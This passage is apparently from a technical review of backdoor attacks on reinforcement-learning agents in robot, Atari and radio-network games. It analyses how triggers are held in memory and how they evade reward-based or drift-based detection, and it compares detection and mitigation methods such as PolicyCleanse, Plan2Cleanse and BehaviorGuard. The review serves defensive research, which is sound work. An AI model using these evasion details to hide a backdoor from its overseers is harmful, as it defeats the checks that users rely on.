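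An attacker can also make the flag more complicated. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that switches the agent back to normal, or making the agent wait after the trigger until it faces an important decision. Both designs remain Markovian if the memory is detailed enough, but neither fits a rule in which the flag never resets and the agent fails as soon as the flag is set.

### Permanent, timed and fading flags

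Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered a permanent effect too easy to notice, so they gave theirs a time limit. Their agent assigned computing jobs to machines in a cloud. A pattern in four to six successive inputs triggered bad assignments for three to seven steps, depending on the version. They generally kept both the trigger and the effect to ten steps or fewer because the agent's LSTM had limited memory, though they also tried an effect lasting 42 steps. In the tests, performance quickly returned to normal once the time limit passed. To represent this limit, the state needs a countdown timer that starts when the adversary completes the trigger.

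These differences have a large effect on how much damage one signal can do. In the original toy game, a signal at the first step sets a permanent flag and reduces the Trojan agent's return from 10 to −8. If the flag lasts for seven steps instead, the return is about 0.6. Suppose finally that the agent has a one-in-ten chance of forgetting the trigger at each step. Its return $V$ from the triggered state then satisfies

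$$V = -1 + 0.9\,\bigl(0.9\,V + 0.1 \times 10\bigr),$$

which gives $V \approx -0.53$. Its return from the start of the game, including the first step, is about 0.53.

If each new signal renews the memory, the adversary's best response to a forgetful agent should be to keep signalling rather than signal once, which would bring the return back down to −8. Longer triggers similarly did better against the ants. A defender who checks a forgetful agent too late may see nothing wrong, whereas a permanent flag still affects the agent long after the trigger.

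### Restarting from the middle of a game

Chen and colleagues search for triggers by repeatedly returning to earlier points in a game and trying different adversary actions from there. They justify this "by the Markov property", but for an agent with memory, the method is valid only if it restores the network's memory as well as the positions of the bodies.

In the toy game with three signals, suppose the search restarts after the adversary has already signalled twice. If the network's memory is restored correctly, one more signal triggers the agent, and its return is −8. If the restart wipes the memory, the adversary needs three more signals, the return is −4.58, and a search that tries only one or two further actions misses the trigger. If the network still has its memory from an earlier attempt that succeeded, the agent falls whatever the adversary does, its return is −10, and the search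 may mistake a harmless action for a trigger.

The paper does not explain how the search avoids these errors. Its algorithms store only a state $s_t$ at each point and calculate the agent's action from it alone, as $\pi^{\text{Trojan}}(s_t)$. Yet Chen and colleagues built their robot and radio-network Trojans with Wang and colleagues' method, which relies on an LSTM. They do not mention an LSTM or describe restoring its memory. An implementation may still restore it, which takes little code if the program can copy the network's memory.

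A strict black-box interface makes this harder because it may offer no way to set the memory. The defender can instead reset the agent and replay every observation from the start of the game. This rebuilds the correct memory, but it takes time. To choose a replacement action for a humanoid, Chen and colleagues simulate 500 short continuations, totalling about 2,000 steps. Replaying the first 60 steps of a game before each continuation would add 30,000 queries to the agent.

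Chen and colleagues guard against false alarms by replaying each candidate trigger to confirm that it works. If the replay starts with the correct memory, it will expose a harmless action that seemed to work only because of leftover memory. But it cannot recover a trigger that the search missed after wiping the memory. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by training their adversary on continuous play, without jumping back to intermediate states, so the Trojan agent's memory builds up naturally.

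Memory also limits what a defender can achieve by overriding the agent's actions. In Chen and colleagues' method, the defender takes control when the adversary's current action resembles part of a known trigger, and returns it to the Trojan policy when the danger seems to have passed. But the network still observes the trigger, and overriding its output doesn't erase the memory. In the three-signal toy game, the agent advances during all three signals, so overriding it at those steps changes nothing. If the adversary then waits, the defender returns control, and an agent with a permanent flag falls at every step from then on. If the flag faded over time, the defender would only need to stay in control until it was gone.

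## Whose reward is counted, and what that choice leaves out

A defender who looks for a trigger, or who overrides an agent that has met one, needs a score that separates good outcomes from bad. Chen and colleagues use the Trojan agent's own reward for both jobs. Let $J(\pi, b)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, over however many steps the defender considers, when the adversary plays the sequence $b$. The detection and mitigation objectives then shorten to

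$$\max_{b} \bigl[-J(\pi^{\text{Trojan}}, b)\bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi} J(\pi, b).$$

Detection thus scores each step by the negated reward, $r_t^{(-)} = -\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t, b_t)$, and mitigation by the reward itself.

The two scores add up to zero at every step, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The game is zero-sum only because Chen and colleagues define the adversary's score that way, and a real attacker may want something else.

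The convention suits a defender because it covers the worst case. In the toy game with a permanent flag, the lowest return any adversary can cause from the start is −8, whether the attacker wants to win a race or embarrass the manufacturer. A second reward function would help predict which damaging sequence a particular attacker prefers, but the defender seldom knows who the attacker is. However, the worst case covers only harm that $\mathcal{R}$ measures, and the defender cannot tell from a low return whether a backdoor caused it.

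### When the trigger hurts both players

The robot games in the backdoor experiments come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), and their original rewards are not zero-sum. In Run to Goal, the winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000, but if neither robot reaches its goal, both get −1000. In Sumo, both players also get −1000 for a draw. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner gets +1000 if it is still standing at the end and 0 otherwise, while the runner gets −1000 either way.

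Ties matter a great deal in the results that Wang and colleagues report for their Trojan agents. The table gives the Trojan agent's results, first without the trigger and then with it:

| Game | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
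| Sumo (Humans) | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

With the ants, the Trojan agent's lost wins become wins for the adversary, as a zero-sum model would suggest. This doesn't happen with the humanoids in Run to Goal, where the trigger cuts the Trojan agent's wins by 37 percentage points but also cuts its losses by 31 points, because more than two thirds of the games now end in a tie. The adversary therefore wins less often than it would have by playing normally.

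Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raises the failing rate by 4 to 33 percent. Their table supports this for three of the games, but not for Run to Goal (Humans). They also argue that the rise in ties counts against the Trojan agent, because its wins fall while its losses rise. In this game, however, its wins fall but its losses do not rise. Longer triggers make the pattern more extreme. With a 50-step trigger, the Trojan humanoid never won, but 95.0 percent of matches were ties, so the adversary won about one in twenty.

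Applying the rewards of Bansal and colleagues to these percentages, while ignoring discounting and any rewards during play, shows that the two possible scores can move in opposite directions. In Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger lowers the Trojan agent's average reward from −58 to −802, so the negated reward rises from 58 to 802, while the adversary's own reward falls from +44 to −584. A defender who searched for moves that maximise the adversary's own reward would therefore reject the trigger. For the ants, the negated reward rises from 2 to 524 and the adversary's own reward from −100 to +476, so maximising either score would lead the defender to the trigger.

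Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, met the same problem when attacking agents that had no backdoor. (The lead author is not the Guo of *PolicyCleanse*.) They point out that most real two-player games are not exactly zero-sum, because designers give both players the same reward for a draw or add small rewards for sensible behaviour along the way. Training an adversary to raise its own reward then need not lower the victim's. Their adversary instead maximises the difference between the two players' values,

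$$\max_{\pi^\alpha} \bigl( V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s) \bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the adversary and $\nu$ the victim. In a zero-sum game $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$, so the difference is just $2V^\alpha$ and the change makes no difference. In the video game StarCraft II, where an agent can collect rewards without harming its opponent, it made a large one. The new adversary won 98 percent of its games, against 31 percent for an adversary trained only on its own reward.

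Chen and colleagues in effect keep only the second term, $-V^\nu$. This is the right choice for a defender, who wants to find out how badly the Trojan agent can do. An adversary that is also rewarded for winning may miss triggers that end in a tie.

The timing of rewards can still make triggers hard to find. Bansal and colleagues gave their robots small rewards at every step for actions such as moving forward and standing up, but phased these out early in training, leaving only a reward at the end of the game. Chen and colleagues search for triggers on the humanoid only ten steps deep, and a game usually lasts much longer. If the final reward were the only one, nearly every ten-step sequence would score zero. The search therefore needs either a reward at every step or some other sign that things are going wrong.

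### Subtracting the trigger's physical effect

A sequence of moves can lower the Trojan agent's return without triggering a backdoor. Guo, Wu and colleagues found a clear case in Sumo-Ants, where a player that falls out of the arena before touching its opponent causes a draw. Their adversary learned to jump off and avoided losing in about 88 percent of its games, although its opponent had no backdoor. Under the rewards of Bansal and colleagues, a draw carries the same penalty for the opponent as a defeat, so a defender who uses the negated final reward would also give jumping off the highest possible score.

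None of these papers defines a measure that separates a trigger's physical effect from the effect of the backdoor, but one can be constructed with the help of a benign agent. If $b^0$ stands for ordinary play by the adversary, the drop in return that $b$ causes is

$$D(\pi, b) = J(\pi, b^0) - J(\pi, b),$$

and the part of the drop due to the backdoor is

$$B(b) = D(\pi^{\text{Trojan}}, b) - D(\pi^{\text{benign}}, b).$$

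Suppose both agents normally earn 10, and the trigger includes a shove that lowers any agent's return by 2. The benign agent's return falls to 8. The Trojan agent also gives up after the shove and loses another 18, so its return falls to −10. Its raw drop is 20, of which 2 comes from the shove itself and 18 from the backdoor. If the adversary instead knocked its opponent down, and this lowered any agent's return by 20, the raw drop and the negated reward would be the same, but $B$ would be zero.

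Calculating $B$ requires four measurements, and Wang and colleagues report three. They test the Trojan agent with and without the trigger, but they test benign agents only against normal opponents. Benign agents might win more or less often against an opponent that performs the trigger. The trigger is standing still at the start of the game, which might well give a normal runner a head start. If a benign humanoid's win rate in Run to Goal rose from 47.4 to 60 percent against such an opponent, the backdoor would account for a drop of about 50 points, rather than the 37 in the table.

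Chen and colleagues tested a benign humanoid against triggers in this game. It won 47.0 percent of its games, compared with 34.7 percent for the Trojan agent. The benign figure is close to the 47.4 percent that Wang and colleagues measured without a trigger. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different agents and triggers, but it suggests that the triggers do little physical harm and that most of the Trojan agent's losses come from the backdoor.

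Both teams that search for triggers also ran their whole search on benign agents and found no triggers. Guo and colleagues add that a Trojan agent's accumulated reward declines in much the same way after a sequence found by their search as after the attacker's real trigger. These checks are useful, but running a new search on a benign agent doesn't show how much harm a particular suspicious sequence does to that agent. That requires replaying the sequence against it.

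The subtraction requires a benign agent, which a user who downloaded the Trojan agent because training was too expensive may not have. Even with one, the subtraction removes only the harm that the sequence would do to both agents. Networks trained separately can have different weaknesses, so if the suspect agent has an accidental weakness that the benign one lacks, $B$ will be large even without a backdoor. Comparing the suspect with several benign agents would show how much these accidental weaknesses vary, but the user would need to obtain them all.

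Hiding the adversary from the agent's observations, as Gleave and colleagues did with their runner, is a simpler test because it needs no second agent. If the damage disappears, the agent was reacting to what it observed. If the damage remains, the cause is physical or lies in the rules. Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on their own victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the share of games that the victim won or tied rose from 26 to 98 percent when the adversary was hidden. In Sumo-Ants, it only rose from 86 to 87 percent, as one would expect if the adversary was exploiting the draw rule. The test would clear a suspect agent that loses only because its opponents jump off. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental weakness, since both work through what the agent sees.

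### Backdoors that barely affect the return

*BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active, so a defence that relies on unusual rewards will miss it. It cites *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), which studies an attacker who tampers with part of the training data.

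Rathbun and colleagues demonstrate something narrower. Earlier attacks of this type inserted rewards well outside the normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, two such attacks produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5, which a simple range check would expose. Rathbun and colleagues keep every reward within the normal range, so the altered rewards look ordinary. But these rewards are in the training data, which the user of a finished agent never sees. For the finished agent, they mainly report the return without the trigger, which should match that of a clean agent, and the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. These results do not measure how the trigger affects the return, so they do not establish the claim for which Yu and colleagues cite them.

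The attacker's goal nevertheless makes that claim plausible. Rathbun and colleagues want the agent to take one fixed target action, $a^+$, "irrespective of the consequences". If the trigger forces this action once, in state $s$, and the agent then returns to normal, the expected loss is

$$V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s, a^+),$$

which is the value of playing on normally minus the value of taking the target action first. The loss can be anything from zero to the whole of the remaining return, and the attack counts as equally successful in either case.

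The experiments include target actions that can leave the agent's return unchanged and others that can reduce it. In Breakout, the target action was to do nothing. Rathbun and colleagues note that a player can often stop moving for several steps without consequence, and the earlier attack with the grey square had to last about 20 states before the agent lost a life. A shorter trigger could therefore control the agent completely without changing its return. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the game. In Highway Merge, a simple driving task, the target action was to merge right. The triggered car inevitably hits another vehicle, which ends the episode and greatly reduces the return.

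Backdoors that don't lower the agent's return also seem easier to implant. All the attacks that Rathbun and colleagues compared worked almost perfectly in Breakout, which they attribute to how little each action matters there. In Highway Merge, their own attack succeeded in 61.6 percent of triggered states and the two older ones in under 2 percent. They suggest that part of the reason is how much return the agent loses by crashing, along with the short training time and the lack of negative rewards. If they are right, a defender who relies on the return to detect backdoors will tend to miss the ones that are easiest to implant.

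Rewards seldom measure everything that matters, so a user may have reason to care about a backdoor even if it doesn't lower the reward. Suppose that a mobile network rewards its controller for the total data it delivers, and that a trigger makes the controller drop one customer in favour of another with an equally good signal. The total stays the same, so the trigger scores nothing on the detection objective. The mitigation objective fails too, because a planner that chooses the action with the highest return would not increase that return by overruling the controller.

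### Watching the actions instead

Yu and colleagues therefore ignore rewards and monitor the agent's action probabilities. From clean runs, they calculate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability that the agent gives to each action $k$. At each later step $t$, they compare the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$ with these values:

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} \left( \frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon} \right)^2.$$

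BDS stands for Behavioral Drift Score, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An agent with two actions might normally give them average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 would then score 0.25. If a trigger shifts the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the score rises to 49, whatever happens to the reward.

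Yu and colleagues score each run by combining its average drift with the share of its steps that have unusual drift scores. They flag a run if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty should trigger a false alarm. On four Atari games, the area under the curve was above 0.90, meaning a backdoored run would score higher than a clean one at least nine times out of ten.

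The competitive robot games needed a different version because drift goes in the opposite direction there. A clean agent's behaviour varies a lot as it responds to its opponent, while the backdoored agents in Sumo had an unusually narrow range of drift scores. Yu and colleagues call drift a universal clue, but a defender has to know which direction of drift indicates a backdoor.

*BehaviorGuard* starts mitigation after five consecutive steps show excessive drift. From then on, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. This is crude, since the ball in Breakout may be in a very different place than it was in those runs. Even so, with the trigger present, the average Breakout score rose from 33.1 to 517.8, above the undefended agent's score of 445.3 without a trigger. In You Shall Not Pass, the agent's win rate under attack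 rose from 18.3 to 47.8 percent.

Yu and colleagues also tested their defence, *BehaviorGuard*, on the attack by Rathbun and colleagues. They report a mitigation rate, the share of lost performance that a defence restores, where 1 means full recovery. *BehaviorGuard* scored 1.090. SHINE and BIRD, two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent, scored 0.722 and 0.641. This is good evidence that *BehaviorGuard* handles an attack that hides its training rewards better than SHINE and BIRD do. But a mitigation rate makes sense only if the attack has reduced performance, so the experiment leaves out the case that motivated the objection, a backdoor that is active while the return looks normal.

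Judging by its formula, the drift score should catch some of these cases and miss others, because its means and standard deviations are averaged over all states. If the agent often assigns high probability to doing nothing in clean play, doing nothing at the attacker's command will not produce much drift, even in a state where a clean agent would have moved. The Breakout backdoor could be hard to detect for this reason.

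The whole procedure took 35 minutes in the single-agent tests, while SHINE took 6.75 hours. But the defender needs action probabilities and a trustworthy record of clean behaviour, and Chen and colleagues' method requires neither. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the record may need updating when the agent meets new opponents, and they have not yet tested an attacker who trains the agent to keep its drift low.

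### Replacing the reward with a rule

Chen and colleagues answer part of this objection. They state that the negated reward "is not intrinsic" to their method, and that a defender can replace it with a rule describing whatever outcome would be unacceptable. Three of their four rules for deciding whether a candidate sequence is a trigger do not depend on the reward.

The exception is the ant. Chen and colleagues play 500 random action sequences against the agent and record the negated return for each. They then measure how far the candidate's negated return $r$ lies above the median $m$ of these 500 values:

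$$\text{index}(r) = \frac{r - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the 500 values from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. The candidate counts as a trigger if it lies more than four times this denominator above the median. If the median is 10 and the MAD is 2, for example, the candidate needs a negated return above about 21.9. The paper compares the index with a threshold of $m + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$, but that threshold is on the scale of $r$, so the comparison presumably applies to $r$.

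Medians make sense here because a few random sequences may set off the backdoor by accident. These extreme values would inflate a mean and standard deviation, which might hide a real trigger. The random sequences also roughly account for physical effects, since they include the harm an opponent does by flailing. They do not account for a well-aimed tackle, which random movement would hardly ever produce.

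If returns were normally distributed, a random sequence would pass this test about three times in 100,000. A random search that tried one sequence in each of 1,000 episodes would then succeed about 3 percent of the time, but Chen and colleagues' random search on the ant succeeded on more than half of the seeds. Either the returns are far from normally distributed or random movements often set off this backdoor. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits their finding that benign ants produced no triggers.

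For the humanoid, a candidate counts as a trigger if it makes the agent fall, which the program detects as a sudden drop in the agent's centre of mass. This rule can handle ties in Run to Goal because it doesn't depend on whether the adversary wins. But a benign humanoid can also fall when pushed, so comparison with a benign agent is even more important for this rule than for the return.

In the radio network, the adversary's device must cause another device to lose a stable connection. That other device is a bystander, which the two-player model treats as part of the environment. A rule of this kind would catch the controller that drops a customer without reducing the total amount of data.

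In Pong and Breakout, Chen and colleagues paint over the cells of their screen grid one at a time. They look for frames in which exactly one cell changes the agent's action when painted over, and accept a trigger if one cell does this more often than any other. This test can detect a backdoor that doesn't lower the agent's score, like the one in Breakout, because it depends on the action rather than the score.

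Falls and lost connections fit easily into the Markov game. If $e_t$ is 1 when the event happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the defender can replace $r_t^{(-)}$ with $e_t$ in the detection objective and search as before. The Atari rule does not fit because it compares the agent's actions on two versions of the same frame, while a reward function $\mathcal{R}(s, a, b)$ receives only the action the agent took. To apply the rule, the defender has to query the policy twice, which is easy with a simulator but is a test of the policy rather than a reward within the game.

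Every such rule also requires the defender to know what to look for. Breakout has only a few possible actions, so the defender could search separately for adversary moves that make the agent choose each one unusually often. A humanoid's actions vary continuously, so the defender cannot search them one by one and has to decide in advance which movements would count as harmful. The attacker can choose a movement that the defender did not think of.

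## Searching the game for triggers and replanning around them

Once a defender has chosen a score, finding a trigger means finding adversary moves that score highly against the frozen agent. Two methods do this for behavioural triggers. PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues, trains an opponent by reinforcement learning. Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, builds a tree of possible move sequences and explores its most promising branches. After finding a trigger, both methods also try to stop the Trojan agent from failing.

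### An opponent that acts and then waits

PolicyCleanse grew out of an experiment in which Guo and colleagues played the failing policy against an opponent that moved at random, and compared its accumulated reward with that of the benign policy. The two were hard to tell apart at the first step, but after about 40 steps the failing policy was clearly behind. It also did badly against an opponent that stood still. A defender who suspects a backdoor is active can therefore do nothing for a while and see whether the agent keeps losing reward.

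The method trains a probing policy, a small neural network that plays the adversary. Each training game has two phases. In the performing phase, the probing policy acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 steps against an ant, and earns the negated reward at each step. In the observing phase, it stays still for 50 steps while the program adds up the agent's negated rewards. The probing policy gets a bonus of 1,000 if an ant's total is abnormally high or if a humanoid falls, and a penalty of 1,000 otherwise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, then makes the more successful moves more likely in the next game.

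In tests on a humanoid game, detection accuracy rose as the observing phase got longer and levelled off at 50 steps. The observing phase also makes the result easier to interpret, because if the agent keeps failing after its opponent has stopped moving, either the opponent has physically disabled it or it is reacting to something it remembers.

Whether a trigger works can depend on the starting position, so Guo and colleagues train a separate probing policy for each of many random seeds, which fix the starting position and other chance events. The trigger detection success rate is the share of seeds on which the search accepts at least one sequence as a trigger. One such seed is enough to classify an agent as a Trojan.

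Guo and colleagues tested 50 Trojan and 50 benign agents in each game and classified all of them correctly. With a single seed, accuracy fell to about 80 percent in three of the four games, but they report that three seeds were enough to catch every Trojan. Even with no false alarms among 50 benign agents, the true false alarm rate could be up to about 6 percent. The full run of 2,500 training iterations took about six hours per agent on one graphics card, though the first trigger generally appeared within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours.

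The search found a trigger on far fewer seeds for some Trojans, with lows of 11.6 percent for ants and 36.6 percent for humanoids after 2,000 iterations. At 11.6 percent, a defender would need 38 independent seeds for a 99 percent chance of finding a trigger, so three seeds are not enough for every kind of Trojan. The hardest Trojans to detect were probably those that stand still or move at random when triggered. They lose less often than Trojans trained to fail fast, and Guo and colleagues found their triggers on fewer seeds.

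### A tree of possible moves

Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from game-playing programs, and does not train a network. The root of the tree is a game state, and each branch is an adversary action leading to the state the simulator produces after both players have moved. The program repeatedly walks down the tree, adds a new action at the end of a branch, simulates the rest of the sequence and records the negated rewards. The sequences are 10 steps long for the humanoid and the radio network, and 60 for the ant.

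A humanoid's actions vary continuously, so the program cannot try them all even for a single step. With a certain probability, it picks a new action at random from the whole range. Otherwise it picks one at random from the Voronoi cell of the best action so far, meaning all the actions closer to that one than to any other tried from the same state.

Suppose an action is a single number between 0 and 1, and the program has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If 0.5 scored best, its cell runs from 0.35 to 0.7, and the program might try 0.6 next. If 0.6 scores higher, its cell runs from 0.55 to 0.75, so the search has narrowed. The occasional random choices keep it from getting stuck there.

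To decide which early actions are promising, the program passes scores back up the tree. The value of an adversary action $b_t$ is the negated reward it produces, plus the discounted value of the best continuation found so far:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, b_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{b_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}).$$

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of continuations instead. If nine continuations of an action score 0 and one scores 10, the average is 1, while the maximum is 10. The maximum suits this search better because the adversary can choose its continuation, and a trigger may be the only one that works. However, the maximum also preserves high scores obtained by chance, which is one reason to replay each candidate before accepting it.

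In a game with random events, PolicyCleanse's reactive policy can have a large advantage over Plan2Cleanse's fixed list of moves. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at each step, and the Trojan agent fails once the adversary has matched its colour ten times in a row. A policy that observes the lamp can succeed every time, whereas a list of ten moves fixed in advance succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If the simulator repeats the same colours whenever it restarts from the same seed, the search can find a matching list by trial and error, but that list will usually fail on other seeds.

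The probing policy has a weakness of its own. Its network has no memory, so it lacks the counter that a fixed list provides.

### Ten billion sequences

If the adversary has ten possible actions and the trigger is one exact sequence of ten, there are $10^{10}$ possible sequences. A simulator that played 1,000 of them per second would need almost four months to try them all. Chen and colleagues allow 1,000 episodes per seed, which would give an unguided search a one-in-ten-million chance of finding the trigger. For the humanoid, there would be about $10^{51}$ ten-step sequences even if each of its 17 joint torques could take only two values.

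The reward can guide the search only if partly correct sequences lower the agent's return. If every correct action lowered it a little, the defender could work out the actions one at a time, with at most ten tries for each and 100 in total. If nothing happens until the whole sequence is right, all the wrong sequences look the same and no method can do better than guessing. The three-signal toy game works this way, and is easy to search only because two actions over three steps give eight sequences.

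Trained Trojans react to a range of similar trigger sequences. In Chen and colleagues' tests, random search found a trigger for the humanoid on 3 percent of seeds within 1,000 episodes, which suggests that about one random episode in 33,000 sets off the backdoor. Random search would essentially never succeed if the agent reacted only to one exact sequence of 170 continuous numbers. But the range of working triggers does not by itself explain why Plan2Cleanse succeeded on nearly every seed with the same number of episodes, so its search must also have had some form of guidance.

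In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) later compared learned backdoors with hard-coded ones, where an if-then rule switches the agent to a separate failing policy when the exact trigger appears. They measured how well several defences could tell backdoored steps from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PolicyCleanse, which Guo also led the work on, averaged 0.718 on the learned backdoors and 0.503 on the hard-coded ones.

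Guo and Huang attribute the failure of methods based on gradients or optimization to the way a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the agent's learned parameters. But PolicyCleanse doesn't use those parameters, only the rewards that the agent earns, so the lack of near-misses seems a better explanation. The evidence is indirect, because Guo and Huang had to adapt PolicyCleanse to judge individual steps, which it was not designed to do. They did not test Plan2Cleanse, but the counting argument implies that a tree search would have the same problem. A hard-coded backdoor can stay hidden only from a user who cannot inspect the agent's program.

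One of Chen and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with this argument. They removed all rewards except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and Plan2Cleanse still succeeded on nearly all of 30 seeds for both robots. The result of the game could guide the search somewhat if a near-miss makes the agent more likely to lose. However, a ten-step search would seldom reach the end of a humanoid game, and the paper does not say whether the simulations continued beyond the tenth step. If they stopped there, almost every sequence would have scored zero, and it is unclear what guided the search.

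### Detection rates

For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues built ten Trojan agents for each environment and ran every method on 500 seeds. The table gives average trigger detection success rates after 1,000 episodes. The radio-network Trojans differ in responsiveness, which is how often the trigger activates the backdoor.

| Trojan agent | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
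| Humanoid | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Ant | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Radio network, most responsive | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Radio network, moderately responsive | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Radio network, least responsive | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

On the ant, training a probing policy with PolicyCleanse did no better than random search within this budget. Chen and colleagues think gradient-based learning tends to get stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the score worse. PolicyCleanse's all-or-nothing bonus may add to the problem, because a sequence that nearly reaches the threshold gets the same penalty of 1,000 as one that does nothing. Only the smaller rewards during the performing phase can differ between them.

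In the radio network, random search did about equally badly at all three levels of Trojan responsiveness, while both guided methods did worse as the Trojans became less responsive. A trigger that seldom works gives the search little feedback, even when the search has found the right moves. PolicyCleanse declined much more steeply. Plan2Cleanse may have declined less because it keeps the best score it has seen, whereas a single success among many failures has little influence on PPO. Chen and colleagues did not run the tree search with averages instead of maxima, which would have tested this explanation.

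When devices were far from the base station and had weak signals, Plan2Cleanse found triggers on 72 percent of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40 percent. The two were about equal when devices were close to the base station. Chen and colleagues explain that strong ordinary signals mask the trigger's effects at that range.

Part of the gap between the methods comes from the limit of 1,000 episodes. Guo and colleagues' humanoid results, as Chen and colleagues read them, reach about 80 percent after 3,000 episodes. A defender can also try more seeds. At 12.1 percent per seed, 18 independent seeds give a 90 percent chance of finding a trigger. Random search on the humanoid would need 76 seeds, or 76,000 episodes, for the same chance, so guidance mainly saves time on this Trojan. More seeds may not help with every agent, though. PolicyCleanse's standard deviation on the least responsive radio-network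 Trojans was 0.133, larger than its average, so it may have missed some of these Trojans on almost every seed.

Chen and colleagues report the average number of simulated steps per trigger. Plan2Cleanse needed 46 on the humanoid and 384 on the ant, while PolicyCleanse needed 765 and 1,296. Forty-six steps are fewer than five ten-step sequences, which seems too few to find a first trigger when random search needs about 33,000 episodes. The figure may be an average over all the triggers found, since sampling from the Voronoi cell of one trigger should quickly produce many similar ones.

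When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the reward at every step, the success rates for both robots hardly changed, and there were no false positives in 100,000 evaluation episodes.

### Overriding the agent

Plan2Cleanse uses its search results to decide when to intervene during play. In the search tree, it marks confirmed triggers and the steps leading up to them as dangerous. When the adversary's action in a real game falls into the Voronoi cell of a dangerous action, Plan2Cleanse runs a second tree search to look for a better action for the agent.

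For the robots, this second search runs 500 short simulations. The first follows the Trojan policy exactly. In the others, the program adds a little random noise to the agent's actions for the first three steps, then lets the Trojan policy continue to a depth of four or five. The agent takes the first action of the simulation with the highest return. Because the Trojan policy's action is one of the candidates, the chosen action should be at least as good over those few steps if the simulator predicts the adversary correctly.

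The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so all the candidates are close to what the Trojan policy would have done. Small corrections may keep a stumbling humanoid upright, but they can hardly make a policy designed to lose play to win. Chen and colleagues therefore want to intervene before the trigger is complete. Intervening early helps if the agent's play deteriorates gradually, but not if it plays normally until the last trigger action, as in the three-signal toy game.

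Replanning worked well for the humanoid in Run to Goal. With triggers present, the Trojan humanoid won 34.7 percent of its games without a defence, 39.7 percent after repair by PolicyCleanse and 53.3 percent with replanning. A benign humanoid won 47.0 percent. Removing the backdoor alone should bring the win rate back to about 47 percent, so at least 6 of the 19 percentage points gained must come from something else, probably the planning itself. Looking a few steps ahead in a simulator can improve any imperfect policy, and it gives the agent information that the benign humanoid didn't have.

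The general benefit of planning could even account for most of the gain. Testing this would require giving the benign humanoid the same planner, a comparison Chen and colleagues do not report. If the benign humanoid also gained 19 points, we would learn little about backdoors from the result.

On the ant, replanning had a lower win rate than PolicyCleanse (31.3 percent versus 40.3 percent). Chen and colleagues say the trigger's effects are subtler and more spread out in this game. The short planning horizon would make that a serious problem, because a triggered ant takes more than 200 steps to lose and the first five may look harmless, whereas a humanoid's fall can show up within five steps.

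In the radio network, replanning restored average data rates to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second for the moderately and least responsive Trojans, compared with 12.1 under a benign controller. PolicyCleanse recovered less, and the difference grew as the Trojans became less responsive.

PolicyCleanse repairs the agent permanently instead of overriding it during play. Guo and colleagues take recordings of games in which the agent failed and replace its actions with ones that earn a higher return. They then retrain the agent to imitate both the corrected games and normal ones. This takes nearly two hours per agent and requires access to the weights. Adding about 1,500 of the triggers found by the search gave the best results, except in the ant game, where adding more than about 1,000 made the result worse.

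The two approaches also differ in when the defender has to do the computation. Replanning takes about 2,000 simulated steps for each action of a robot. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 50,000 examples they used to retrain the robots with PolicyCleanse, and consider the two amounts similar. But retraining happens once, while replanning reaches 50,000 steps after 25 actions and starts again whenever the alarm goes off. A robot that chose 50 actions per second would need a simulator capable of 100,000 steps per second. In the radio network, where each decision takes only about 50 simulated steps, the average delay was 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a controller that has between 10 milliseconds and a second to respond.

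### Trigger or natural weakness?

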